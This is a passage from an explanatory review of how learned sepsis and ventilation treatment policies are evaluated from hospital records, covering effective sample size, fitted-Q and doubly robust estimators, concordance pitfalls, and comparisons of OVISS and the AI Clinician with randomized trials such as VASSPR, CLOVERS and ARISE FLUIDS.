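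Wei and colleagues prove that their estimator is accurate if the ratio π/μ at step t is never more than 1 + a/t^α, where a is positive and α is greater than 1. This condition limits the guarantee to policies that almost copy the doctors at later steps. With a = 1 and α = 2, for example, a patient's total weight can never exceed 3.7, but the ratio at step 18 can be at most 1.003. A treatment that doctors give 70% of the time could then have a probability of at most 70.2% under the policy.

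### A published table with an effective sample size of 80

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, are unusual in publishing the ESS of every policy they compare. Their system sorts doctors' decisions by quality, infers a reward from the sorted decisions and then learns a policy with deep Q-learning. They trained it on three quarters of 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV and tested it on the rest, using a weighted per-decision estimate. These are some of the results:

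| Policy | Effective sample size | Estimated value | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| Neural fitted Q (an older learning method) | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| Deep Q-learning | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |
| Smart Imitator, best version | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |

The sample sizes count treatment steps, not patients. The test set had about 3,080 patients with 12 steps each, so neural fitted Q's 80 steps equal the full stays of six or seven patients, far too few to conclude that it is better than the doctors. Smart Imitator's 860 steps equal the stays of about 70 patients, which is better but still only 2.3% of the test data.

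The two outcome columns are also inconsistent. Deep Q-learning has a much lower estimated value than the doctors, yet its estimated mortality is also lower. Perera and colleagues estimated mortality by grouping patients according to their expected returns and looking up how many patients in each group had died. This only works if groups with higher expected returns have fewer deaths, but for neural fitted Q they sometimes had more. The figure for Smart Imitator has a margin of ±0.01 percentage points, which is too small to reflect the real uncertainty about its effect on patients.

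### Predicting the value with a model

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids weights altogether by learning the Q-function of the target policy:

1. Start with any guess for Q.
2. For every recorded step, calculate r + γ × [sum over treatments a′ of π(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)].
3. Train a network to predict these numbers from the state and treatment, and use it as the new Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until Q settles, then average the policy's Q-values over the patients' first states.

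This method differs from Q-learning only in step 2, which averages over the treatments the policy would give instead of taking the highest value. This removes one source of overestimation. It doesn't help with treatments that doctors rarely gave, because the network extrapolates their values from other treatments, and its output doesn't show which values are extrapolated. These values may also barely change from one random subset of the data to the next, so a confidence interval can be narrow even when the estimate is wrong.

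In the example from the section on learning a policy, five patients got treatment B and all five survived, although its true survival rate was 70%. If researchers evaluate "always give B" on the same records, fitted Q-evaluation returns the same false value of 1.00. Survival counts as +1 and death as −1, so the correct value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. On new records with five other patients who got B, the estimate would be right on average. If nobody in the new records got B, the estimate would depend on what value the network happens to assign to B without data.

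Reporting the learned policy's own Q-values as its estimated value is even worse. Across about 450 training runs on Rhee's stroke registry, those Q-values were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. If the same factor applied elsewhere, a published gain of 0.10 would shrink to 0.02 at most. Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation only because it was the least bad option, since importance sampling had an effective sample size of 0.21%, far below Rhee's minimum of 10%.

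A related approach is to learn how patients respond to treatment and run the policy in the resulting simulator. *EHR-MPC* (2026) evaluates sepsis policies both this way and with weighted importance sampling, because simulation depends on the simulator's accuracy and importance sampling gives highly variable estimates. But EHR-MPC uses the same simulator to choose treatments, so its policies will naturally look good when simulated.

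### Combining weights and predictions

For a single decision, *doubly robust* estimation averages the following over patients:

[sum over treatments a′ of π(a′ | s) × Q(s, a′)] + [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × [r − Q(s, a)].

The first part is the model's prediction. The second is the prediction's error for the treatment the patient actually got, multiplied by her weight.

Suppose a policy treats everyone, the true survival rate with treatment is 80%, and the model predicts 70%. Doctors treated 50 of 100 patients, of whom 40 survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 2, so the survivors add 40 × 2 × 0.3 = 24 and the deaths subtract 10 × 2 × 0.7 = 14. The average correction over all 100 patients is (24 − 14) / 100 = 0.10, which raises the estimate from 70% to the correct 80%.

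If the weights are wrong but the prediction is right, the errors cancel and the estimate is also correct. For example, with a prediction of 80% and a weight of 2.5, the survivors add 20 points and the deaths subtract 20. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 70% and a weight of 2.5, the estimate is 82.5% instead of 80%. Perera and colleagues rejected the method because they doubt that either part can be accurate enough in complex medical data.

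With many decisions, the formula becomes

V = average of { V(s₀) + sum over steps t of γᵗ × wₜ × [rₜ + γ × V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] },

where V(s) is the policy's average Q in state s. The weights are products again, so a few patients can dominate the correction. This is how Pei and colleagues got an estimate of −1.498 on a scale that ends at −1. Capping the weights or dividing by their sum makes such results rarer, but it can't supply the missing patients.

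Agreement between methods is also easy to overrate. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy* reports four estimates for each policy, from a simulator, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust method. Four estimates are better than one, but the doubly robust estimate uses the fitted Q-values. All four also rely on the same records, so they share any errors in how the researchers built the states or in what doctors wrote down.

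### The criticism of the AI Clinician's estimate

The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling to estimate its value at 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. If the policy always gave its recommended treatment, any patient whose care differed from it even once would get a weight of 0. To avoid this, they assumed that the policy would give the recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time. This keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. If the 1% is split evenly among the other 24 treatments, a patient whose care differed at one step gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of one whose care always matched, other things being equal.

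The estimate is suspiciously high. Survival earned 100 points at the end of the record, with a discount of 0.99 per step, so a survivor with a full 18-window record has a return of 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3. With 16.4% mortality, the doctors' average return should be about 0.672 × 84.3 = 56.7, which fits their estimated value well. By the same calculation, a value of 84.5 means that almost nobody would die, which no choice of fluid and vasopressor doses could plausibly achieve for sepsis. The figure of just under 8% mortality in an earlier section is an upper limit that ignores discounting.

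The spread of the estimates also suggests that weighted importance sampling is giving nearly all the weight to one survivor or a handful. When the developers redrew the test patients at random 2,000 times, the median estimate was 84.5, and the middle half ran from 84.3 to 87.7. The ends of that range are close to the returns of single survivors with 18 and 14 windows, respectively. This isn't proof, because a mixture of patients with records of different lengths could produce the same numbers, but the developers would need to rule out the possibility that so few survivors dominate the estimate.

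Gottesman and colleagues had warned in 2018, using sepsis as their example, that estimates for such policies can depend on a few patients and on how researchers summarise a patient's history. In their 2019 guidelines, they advised readers to ask how large the effective sample was, whether the data included everything that doctors acted on, and whether the policy would behave sensibly in future patients. Also in 2019, Jeter and colleagues looked at what the AI Clinician would do for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned optimal treatment. Such checks matter because an average value can hide recommendations that any doctor would reject.

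The developers published a longer explanation of their work the same year, but much of their defence was already in the original study. They had limited the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and had chosen importance sampling because model-based estimates tend to be more biased. They had also tested the policy in other hospitals, and they said it would need clinical trials. These points are reasonable, but none of them increases the effective sample size.

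In another, less reassuring check, the researchers kept one policy fixed and estimated the doctors' habits in 500 different ways, clustering the patients differently each time. The lower 95% limit for the AI Clinician was above the upper limit for the doctors in only 66.4% of cases. In the other third, changing how the researchers modelled the doctors was enough to remove the AI Clinician's clear advantage.

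### Why the best of many policies looks too good

Researchers usually train many policies and report the one with the highest estimated value. Suppose 500 policies are equally good and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be about 15 points too high. Estimates for similar policies have similar errors, which reduces the inflation but does not eliminate it.

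The AI Clinician's developers picked the policy with the highest *lower* confidence limit. This seemingly cautious rule can favour the wrong policies when effective samples are tiny. If each estimate depends on five patients, each with an 80% chance of survival, all five survive for about a third of the policies. Resampling these patients always gives five survivors, so the interval for those policies has almost no width and its lower limit is close to the maximum.

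Redrawing patients, or *bootstrapping*, is still the usual way to calculate these intervals. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used 10,000 redraws to compare an AI policy with doctors on 6,928 MIMIC-IV patients, and repeated the comparison in groups of complex cases. More redraws calculate the interval more precisely, but they can't show what would have happened to patients who aren't in the data, and this problem is worse in smaller subgroups. In the example with six matching patients, if the one with a weight of 100 survived, she survives in every redraw that includes her.

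Choosing among rewards and evaluation methods has the same effect as choosing among policies. In Rhee's data, the estimated gain was 0.0069 with a standard reward (p = 0.048) and 0.0101 after adding an interim reward (p = 0.0002). A researcher could report only the second. *Position* describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data. The learned policies' performance varied considerably with the evaluation measure and the problem setup, and some policies did worse than random treatment.

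To remove the inflation from selection, researchers can make every choice on one set of patients and evaluate the final policy once on another. Errors that both sets share will remain, and if the final test has a small effective sample, the estimate will have a very wide margin of error.

### Comparing patients whose care matched the advice

A *concordance analysis* compares the outcomes of patients whose care was close to the policy's advice with the outcomes of other patients. It is popular because the result is easy to understand. But it can make a useless policy look excellent, because doctors and the policy agree more easily on stable patients. When a patient needs no vasopressor, both will give none for days, whereas they can differ at every step for a patient in severe shock.

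Suppose a system recommends ventilator settings that have no effect on any patient's outcome. There are 700 easy patients, who average 24 ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator, usually out of 28), and 300 difficult ones, who average 10. Doctors' settings match the system's recommendations for 80% of the easy patients and 40% of the difficult ones.

| | Easy patients | Difficult patients | Average ventilator-free days |
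|---|---|---|---|
| Care matched the advice | 560 | 120 | 21.5 |
| Care did not match | 140 | 180 | 16.1 |

Matched patients have 5.4 more ventilator-free days, although the advice had no effect.

Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) describes a study of VentPilot, an offline reinforcement learning system for ventilator settings that also learns from intensivists' preferences. Researchers in South Korea and the United States developed the system on 3,002 adults and published the study in October 2026. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients at Seoul National University Hospital, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic.

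The researchers weighted the patients to make the groups more comparable, which the example above doesn't do. Weighting would have removed the false benefit in that example if the records had included how difficult each patient was. But weighting can't correct for differences that the records don't contain, and doctors judge a patient's difficulty partly at the bedside. The larger effect also came from the smaller group. Fitted Q-evaluation favoured VentPilot too, but its result is on the scale of the study's reward, so it doesn't confirm the 5.0 days. The Mayo result is encouraging because it comes from a different hospital, but nobody knows how much of the 3.1 days would remain if doctors followed the advice.

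The AI Clinician's developers presented a similar comparison, in which mortality was higher the further patients' doses were from the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that this pattern can also appear for policies with no merit. For example, patients who get no vasopressor match the policy "never give a vasopressor" most closely, and they survive most often because they are the least ill. Researchers who use a concordance analysis should therefore also run it on a deliberately useless policy. If that policy also appears to save lives, the original result is little evidence that the recommended doses are better.

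### Reporting a range for treatments that doctors rarely gave

If almost no patients in the records got a treatment, any single estimate of the value of a policy that uses it is partly a guess. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much such guesses matter in ICU-Sepsis, the benchmark that Gross analyzed with a model checker. It has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of them occurred more than 20 times in the records and so count as supported. For the other 15,587, the benchmark is built on the assumption that a rare treatment works like the average of the common ones in the same state.

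Under this assumption, choosing treatments at random saves 78.0% of patients, almost as many as the doctors' 78.2%. The benchmark's software also offers the opposite assumption, that any rare treatment kills the patient. Survival is then 0.8% with random choices and 41.6% with the doctors' choices. The doctors' figure falls so far because nearly half of their simulated patients get at least one rare treatment.

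Alif and colleagues propose reporting both figures as the ends of a range. The lower end needs no assumption about the rare treatments, because no outcome is worse than death. The upper end depends on the assumption of *no hidden benefit*, meaning that rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones. Without that assumption, the upper end would have to count everyone who gets a rare treatment as surviving.

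| Policy | Lower end | Upper end with no hidden benefit | Upper end without that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy that uses only common treatments | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning, allowed to pick rare treatments | 70.5% | 80.2% | 83.8% |
| Doctors | 41.6% | 78.2% | 89.2% |
| Random treatment | 0.8% | 78.0% | 99.7% |

One policy is certain to be better than another only if the lower end of its estimated range is above the upper end of the other's. Without an assumption about rare treatments, none of the 19 policies in this comparison is certain to beat the doctors, or even random treatment. Alif and colleagues also compared policies from 20 learning methods. Among the pairs in which at least one policy used rare treatments, they could rank 6.6% without the assumption about those treatments and 46.3% with it. If rare treatments could have a tenth of their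 largest possible hidden benefit, the share fell to 24.9%. For batch-constrained Q-learning, that tenth is only 0.4 percentage points of survival.

The method was tested in a sepsis simulator, where the true policy values are known. When it used the simulator's exact probabilities for common treatments, none of the 152,237 rankings it certified was wrong. When it had to estimate those probabilities from simulated records, as it would with real patients, about one certified ranking in ten was wrong. The method's ranges therefore cover only the uncertainty about rare treatments, and not confounding or random error in the estimates for common treatments.

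Even so, this seems a clear improvement on current practice. It is another reason to restrict a policy to treatments with enough support, because the policy's range then shrinks to a single number, as in the first row of the table.

### When the published data have lost the answer

The records can also make it impossible to determine a policy's value. In the earlier example, where the dataset merged patients with rising and falling lactate, 58% of the treated patients survived, but 70% of all patients would have survived if everyone had been treated.

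Lee and colleagues show how to calculate the uncertainty that merging creates. Suppose an analyst knows how often doctors treated each group (80% and 20%) but not which patients belonged to which group. Based on the merged records, the survival rate under a policy of treating everyone could be anywhere from 36% to 74%. Adding more patients wouldn't narrow this range, because the records still wouldn't show which group each patient belonged to. With the same treatment rates but different outcomes and group sizes, the range could be as wide as 60 percentage points, which can happen when a fifth of the patients have rising lactate. Researchers can calculate this maximum width before anyone looks at the outcomes, so a hospital could check a dataset before releasing it.

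Researchers may be able to compare two policies even when they can't reliably estimate the value of either one. If both policies would treat all the merged patients identically, the unknown part of their values is the same and cancels out, so the difference depends only on the other patients. This is a good reason to estimate the difference directly instead of subtracting one uncertain value from another.

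Lee and colleagues also give a procedure for deciding which distinctions to restore. They tested it on 24 tasks built from video recommendation data, where splitting each merged record into up to 64 categories typically reduced the uncertainty by 93%. They have not shown a similar reduction for hospital records, where extra categories could make patients easier to identify.

*The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) concludes that medical researchers rely too much on off-policy evaluation, partly because so few studies have followed patients forward in time. That seems right. These methods are useful for rejecting bad policies and deciding which to test further, but they can rarely establish that a policy very different from normal care would be better for patients.

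### The minimum to ask of a reported estimate

A reader should be able to find all of the following in a study that claims a learned policy would improve outcomes:

- **The effective sample size, in patients.** Even with 100 patients and 80% survival, the 95% interval is about 8 percentage points either way. The study should also give the figure for the patients for whom the policy disagrees with doctors, because they are the reason to use it.
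- **The weights.** The average should be close to 1. The researchers should report how much of the total belongs to the heaviest patient, and what happens to the estimate without that patient.
- **The estimate as a death rate, after allowing for discounting.** If it means that hardly anyone would die of septic shock, something has gone wrong.
- **Results from at least two kinds of estimator**, one based on weights and one on predictions.
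- **The same calculation for simple policies.** A network that imitates doctors should score about the same as the doctors. If random treatment or no treatment scores well, the evaluation is at fault.
- **How many policies, rewards and settings the researchers tried**, with a final result from patients who played no part in those choices, preferably at another hospital.
- **How often the policy recommends treatments with little support**, and how low its value could be if those treatments do harm.

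## Comparing learned advice with randomized trials

Hidden confounding and small effective samples limit what records can show about a learned policy, but sometimes a randomized trial has tested nearly the same change in treatment. Trials assign treatments at random, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment can't distort the comparison. Such trials have found no survival benefit from two changes that learned policies recommended: starting vasopressin at a lower dose of norepinephrine, and giving less fluid and more vasopressor.

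### How to make the comparison

A policy can recommend something different for every patient at every hour, while a trial usually compares two rules that apply to everyone. To compare the two, researchers can first express the general direction of the policy's advice as a rule, such as "start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.2 instead of 0.4". They can then find a trial that made a similar comparison in similar patients, and work out what result it should have produced if the policy's estimated benefit were real.

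A trial can miss a real benefit if it changes the treatment of too few patients. Suppose that getting a drug early prevents 5 deaths in every 100 patients, but only 40 of every 100 patients in the trial's early-treatment group get it earlier than they otherwise would, because the rest never become ill enough or their doctors ignore the protocol. Mortality then differs between the groups by only 2 percentage points. If the confidence interval extends 3 points either way, the researchers will probably report no significant difference.

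### OVISS and its advice on vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. Their study, OVISS, used the records of 14,453 patients from 232 US hospitals. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

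Each record covered a stay in one-hour steps and ended when the patient had been off norepinephrine for 12 hours, left intensive care or reached 120 hours. At each step, the only decision was whether to start vasopressin. The state combined 14 hourly measurements with facts such as age and earlier illnesses. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

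The policy recommended vasopressin for far more patients than had received it:

| Test data | Patients | Doctors started vasopressin | Policy would start it | Median norepinephrine dose at the start, doctors | Same, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 49% | 87% | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 20% | 89% | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 18 Pittsburgh-area hospitals | 6,251 | 24% | 87% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
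| All three | 10,217 | 31% | 87% | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Doses throughout this section are in micrograms per kg per minute. The policy would also start the drug in less severe illness, at a median SOFA score of 7 instead of 9. The difference in timing was small: the policy's median start was 4 hours after the onset of shock, compared with 5 for doctors, while in MIMIC-IV it was an hour later than theirs.

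The policy's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 points on the reward scale (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients, the interval was −48 to 129.

The best-known result comes from a concordance analysis in which Kalimouttou and colleagues checked, for every hour, whether the doctor's decision matched the policy's, and weighted patients to adjust for recorded differences. The odds of death in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched the policy (95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 41% of the patients in the three outside datasets died, so if the association were causal, following the policy would lower that to about 36%.

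Some readers took the finding as causal. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, one commentator said the study shows "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". But of the 2,362 patients who were recommended vasopressin by the policy and received it, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour.

Confounding could bias this result in either direction. Doctors usually give vasopressin to sicker patients, which would make matching the policy look dangerous, but their decisions match policies more easily for milder patients, which would make it look safe. One secondary result looks suspicious. Matching the policy was associated with less than half the odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). Vasopressin may help the kidneys, but that is a very large effect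 for a change in who gets a second vasopressor and when.

### How well OVISS stood up to its own checks

The study's E-value is 1.46 for the estimate and 1.27 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, so an unrecorded factor wouldn't need to be very strong to explain the association. The researchers had no data on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and a team that drains an abscess quickly may well add vasopressin promptly too.

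They also ran two falsification tests with negative controls. In the first, the outcome was whether deaths fell in odd or even hours. Agreement with the policy wasn't associated with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44), but the test would almost certainly have passed even with strong confounding by severity, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both odd and even hours.

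The second test replaced the policy with a rule to start vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Following this rule wasn't associated with mortality either (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The rule is a real treatment strategy, so it should show some benefit if early vasopressin saves lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues count the lack of association as reassuring, but it suggests that any benefit of the policy comes from choosing the right patients and times, not simply from starting early.

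Under the other simple rules in the study, doctors would wait until shock is severe or prolonged, for example until lactate exceeds 4 or the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7. These rules were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own decisions. The rule "start at a norepinephrine dose of 0.2" would have been a more useful comparison, because a doctor could follow it without software.

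The association with mortality also depended on how the researchers had set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The last result is partly expected, because at 0.95 per hour, survival a day later counts for only 29% of its full value. Still, a hospital relying on the association would have to believe that the original choices were right.

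### What earlier trials suggested

Some trial evidence already favoured starting vasopressin earlier. The *Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial* (VASST) compared vasopressin with norepinephrine alone in 778 patients and found no overall survival benefit. But *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that among patients who needed less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, 28-day mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it. For a 75 kg patient, that threshold is 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute, the same as the median in OVISS.

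However, the test for a difference in effect between milder and sicker patients gave p = 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. In VANISH, a later trial, doctors started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* notes that fewer patients needed kidney support, but overall mortality didn't fall.

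*ABC'S of AI* cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04) and describes the OVISS result as better than expected from this estimate. At 41% mortality, OVISS's odds ratio corresponds to a relative risk of about 0.88, just inside that interval. The claimed benefit was therefore optimistic but possible, and testing it required a trial of vasopressin timing.

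### The VASSPR trial

Researchers at Intermountain Health published a randomized trial in JAMA in October 2026. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) identifies it as VASSPR, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, which Intermountain had registered in January 2024. Intermountain registered it over a year before OVISS came out, so the researchers did not design it to test the OVISS policy, but the thresholds they chose happen to suit that purpose well.

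*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated monthly between two recommendations. One was to start vasopressin when the patient's other vasopressors reached a norepinephrine-equivalent dose of 0.1, and the other was to start it at 0.4. Each hospital's first threshold was chosen at random, and patients kept the threshold that applied when they enrolled.

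The electronic order was for nurses to start vasopressin at the assigned threshold, and a pop-up message reminded doctors who hadn't placed the order. Doctors could still ignore the recommendation for any patient. Any adult getting vasopressors for septic shock was eligible for the trial, and the main outcome was death within 28 days.

Between February 2024 and July 2025, 3,959 adults took part. Europa Press reports no significant differences between the groups in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports that no other outcome improved. The main secondary outcome was days alive without kidney support, so the trial showed no sign of the large kidney benefit in OVISS.

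How strongly this counts against OVISS depends on how small a difference the trial could detect. Peltan and colleagues had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. With nearly twice as many patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points, and the 95% interval should extend about 3 points either side of the estimate.

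If OVISS's odds ratio of 0.81 is the true effect of early vasopressin, a mortality of 33% would fall to 28.5%, and the trial would have had almost a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But Peltan and colleagues expected only about 70% of patients to reach the lower threshold, with 40% mortality among them. If only those patients benefit, the same odds ratio lowers overall mortality by 3.5 points, and the chance of detecting that is about two in three. The chance would be lower still if many doctors ignored the threshold.

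VASSPR therefore makes a benefit as large as OVISS's less likely but doesn't rule it out. A firmer conclusion would require the confidence interval and the difference in when the two groups actually received vasopressin, and the news reports include neither. The trial's lead investigator, Ithan Peltan, told Europa Press that it's safe to wait and see whether a patient gets worse. Whether the trial supports that claim also depends on the interval, because a trial of this size could miss a harm of 1 or 2 points from waiting.

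The trial compared 0.1 with 0.4, a wider contrast than the 0.20 and 0.37 in OVISS, so a general advantage of starting earlier should have been easier to see. Still, 0.1 may be too early and 0.2 may be better. In the hospital records that de Nadal examined, new atrial fibrillation or reduced blood flow to the fingers or bowel occurred in 9 of 19 patients who got vasopressin before norepinephrine reached 0.25, and in 7 of 38 whose doctors withheld it above that dose. These groups are very small and not comparable, but they show that one can find records that suggest the opposite of OVISS.

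### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician advised a shift from fluid to vasopressors, and two large trials have tested a similar shift. CLOVERS, published in 2023, enrolled patients at 60 US hospitals whose blood pressure was still low after one to three litres of fluid. ARISE FLUIDS, the emergency-department trial by Peake and colleagues, kept patients on the assigned strategy for at least six hours.

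| | CLOVERS | ARISE FLUIDS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,563 | 1,000 |
| Longest time on the assigned strategy | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Difference in fluid between the groups | About 2.1 litres | About 1.1 litres |
| Deaths with less fluid and earlier vasopressors | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Deaths with more fluid and later vasopressors | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Comparison (95% interval) | 0.9 points lower (4.4 lower to 2.6 higher) | Relative risk 1.14 (0.85 to 1.54) |

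Both trials counted deaths up to day 90, though CLOVERS counted only deaths before the patient went home. The strategies led to different treatment in CLOVERS, where 59% of the restricted-fluid group got vasopressors, compared with 37% of the other group. The AI Clinician's increase in vasopressor use was smaller, from 17% to 30% of the time, although the two sets of figures measure different things.

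A rough combination of the two trials gives a relative risk of 1.01, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.22. The AI Clinician's developers estimated a value that would mean mortality below 8% instead of 16.4%, a relative risk below 0.5. If most of that benefit came from replacing fluid with vasopressors, these trials should have shown it. Even at the favourable end of the combined interval, mortality would fall only from 16.4% to about 14%.

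The interval reported in ARISE FLUIDS runs from 2 fewer deaths per 100 patients to almost 8 more, which is hard to reconcile with the large benefits that researchers have estimated from records. One doctor commenting on the trial for the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal thought the debate could now be put aside, but the interval is too wide to justify that.

Both trials match the AI Clinician less closely than VASSPR matches OVISS. They started in the first hours of care, while the AI Clinician learned from up to three days in intensive care, by which time doctors are often trying to stop giving fluid. The 2022 CLASSIC trial covers part of this gap. It compared fluid restriction with standard care throughout the intensive-care stay in 1,554 patients with septic shock, and 90-day mortality was 42.3% with restriction and 42.1% with standard care. CLASSIC didn't set out to give vasopressors earlier,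 so the AI Clinician's combination of fluid and vasopressor doses over several days remains untested.

### Could the advice still help individual patients?

Defenders of these policies can fairly reply that the trials tested fixed strategies. If early vasopressin lowers mortality by 6 points in half of all patients and raises it by 6 in the other half, a trial would show no average difference. A policy that gave early vasopressin only to the half it helps would save 3 more patients in every 100 than either fixed strategy.

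This defence is weak for OVISS, because the policy recommends vasopressin for 87% of patients. If the average effect of early vasopressin is zero and those 87% benefit by 5 points each, the other 13% must lose about 33 points each. Even if the average benefit is really 2 points, which VASSPR could have missed, the other 13% must still lose about 18 points each. It would be surprising if the drug did that much harm to one patient in eight.

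The policy may still be good at choosing when to start. Its starting doses varied widely. A quarter were at 0.08 or below, lower than VASSPR's early threshold, and a quarter were at 0.45 or above, higher than its late one. Some patients in the high group may already have been on a high dose when their records began. The factors that influenced the policy most were the time since the onset of shock, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, and no trial has assigned patients to timing based on all four.

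The defence is stronger for the AI Clinician, which sometimes recommends less vasopressor than doctors gave, but the subgroup results of ARISE FLUIDS do not support it.

Trials that cast doubt on the general direction of the learned advice also remove one of the main reasons for trusting its recommendations for individual patients, though they don't prove those recommendations wrong. The evidence for both comes from the same records and estimators. If those methods exaggerated the benefit of a change that affects most patients, there is less reason to trust them on finer distinctions, which each depend on fewer patients.

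### What a reanalysis of trial data could decide

The trials' own data could help to settle this. According to the protocol, researchers can ask Intermountain for VASSPR's data, without names, once the main results are out. They could then test OVISS as follows:

1. Fix the policy before looking at any outcomes.
2. Use each patient's measurements at enrolment to work out whether the policy favours starting vasopressin early or waiting.
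3. Within each of these two groups, compare patients whose hospital happened to be using the lower threshold with those whose hospital was using the higher one.

Grouping patients by later measurements would bias the comparison. Early vasopressin lowers the norepinephrine dose, so patients who received it and patients who did not may have the same dose at hour 6 even if one group was sicker at the start.

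Suppose the results looked like this:

| Policy's advice at enrolment | Share of patients | Deaths, lower threshold | Deaths, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start early | 80% | 29% | 30% |
| Wait | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The trial shows no overall difference, yet following the policy would give a mortality of 0.8 × 29% + 0.2 × 30% = 29.2%. Roughly half the patients were assigned to the strategy the policy prefers, and each gets a weight of about 2. The effective sample size is therefore almost 2,000, whereas some estimates from records use only a handful of patients.

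Even so, VASSPR could detect only a fairly large advantage. In this example, the policy beats "lower threshold for everyone" by 0.8 percentage points, with an interval of about 1.3 points either way, so the data could rule out a gain of 3 points but couldn't confirm one of 0.8. A new trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 29.2% would need about 100,000 patients. Combining several trials would help. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic that plans to randomize 300 patients through the hospital's electronic record system.

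The same approach would work for the AI Clinician if analysts sorted patients in CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS by whether the policy would give them fluid or a vasopressor first. It can't test what either policy advises later in the stay, because the researchers randomized only the overall strategy. To judge those later decisions, analysts would again have to rely on what doctors chose to do.

Trial data could also show how far to trust the methods that researchers use on records. *Effect of early adjunctive vasopressin initiation for septic shock patients* (White, Costa-Pinto and colleagues, 2025) applied *target trial emulation* to this question. In this method, researchers write down the trial they would like to run and then apply its rules to past patients. They could emulate VASSPR with Intermountain's records from before 2024, using the trial's thresholds and outcomes, and then repeat the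 analysis with the weighted regression from OVISS. If either method found a clear survival benefit where VASSPR found none, its estimates for other hospitals would need a correction at least as large as that discrepancy before anyone acted on them.

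## Testing a system at the bedside

Randomized trials have tested treatment changes like those that learned policies recommend, but they have not tested what happens when a program gives that advice to a doctor treating a patient. The doctor may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and the program may receive the hospital's data late or not at all. Developers usually look for these problems in stages, starting with checks that involve no patients and ending with a randomized trial.

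### Checking the advice against known hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, checked whether the AI Clinician would make decisions that experts consider obviously dangerous. They used a method from safety engineering in which developers list the hazards, turn them into requirements, test the system, and change the design if it fails. They defined four hazards and counted how often doctors in MIMIC-III had made each decision:

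| Situation | Decision counted as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 54% |
| Pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose (over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 2.5% |
| Pressure of 55 or less, and low pressure in the large veins | No fluid | 54% |
| Pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid already retained, and high pressure in the large veins | More than 240 mL of fluid per hour | 37% |

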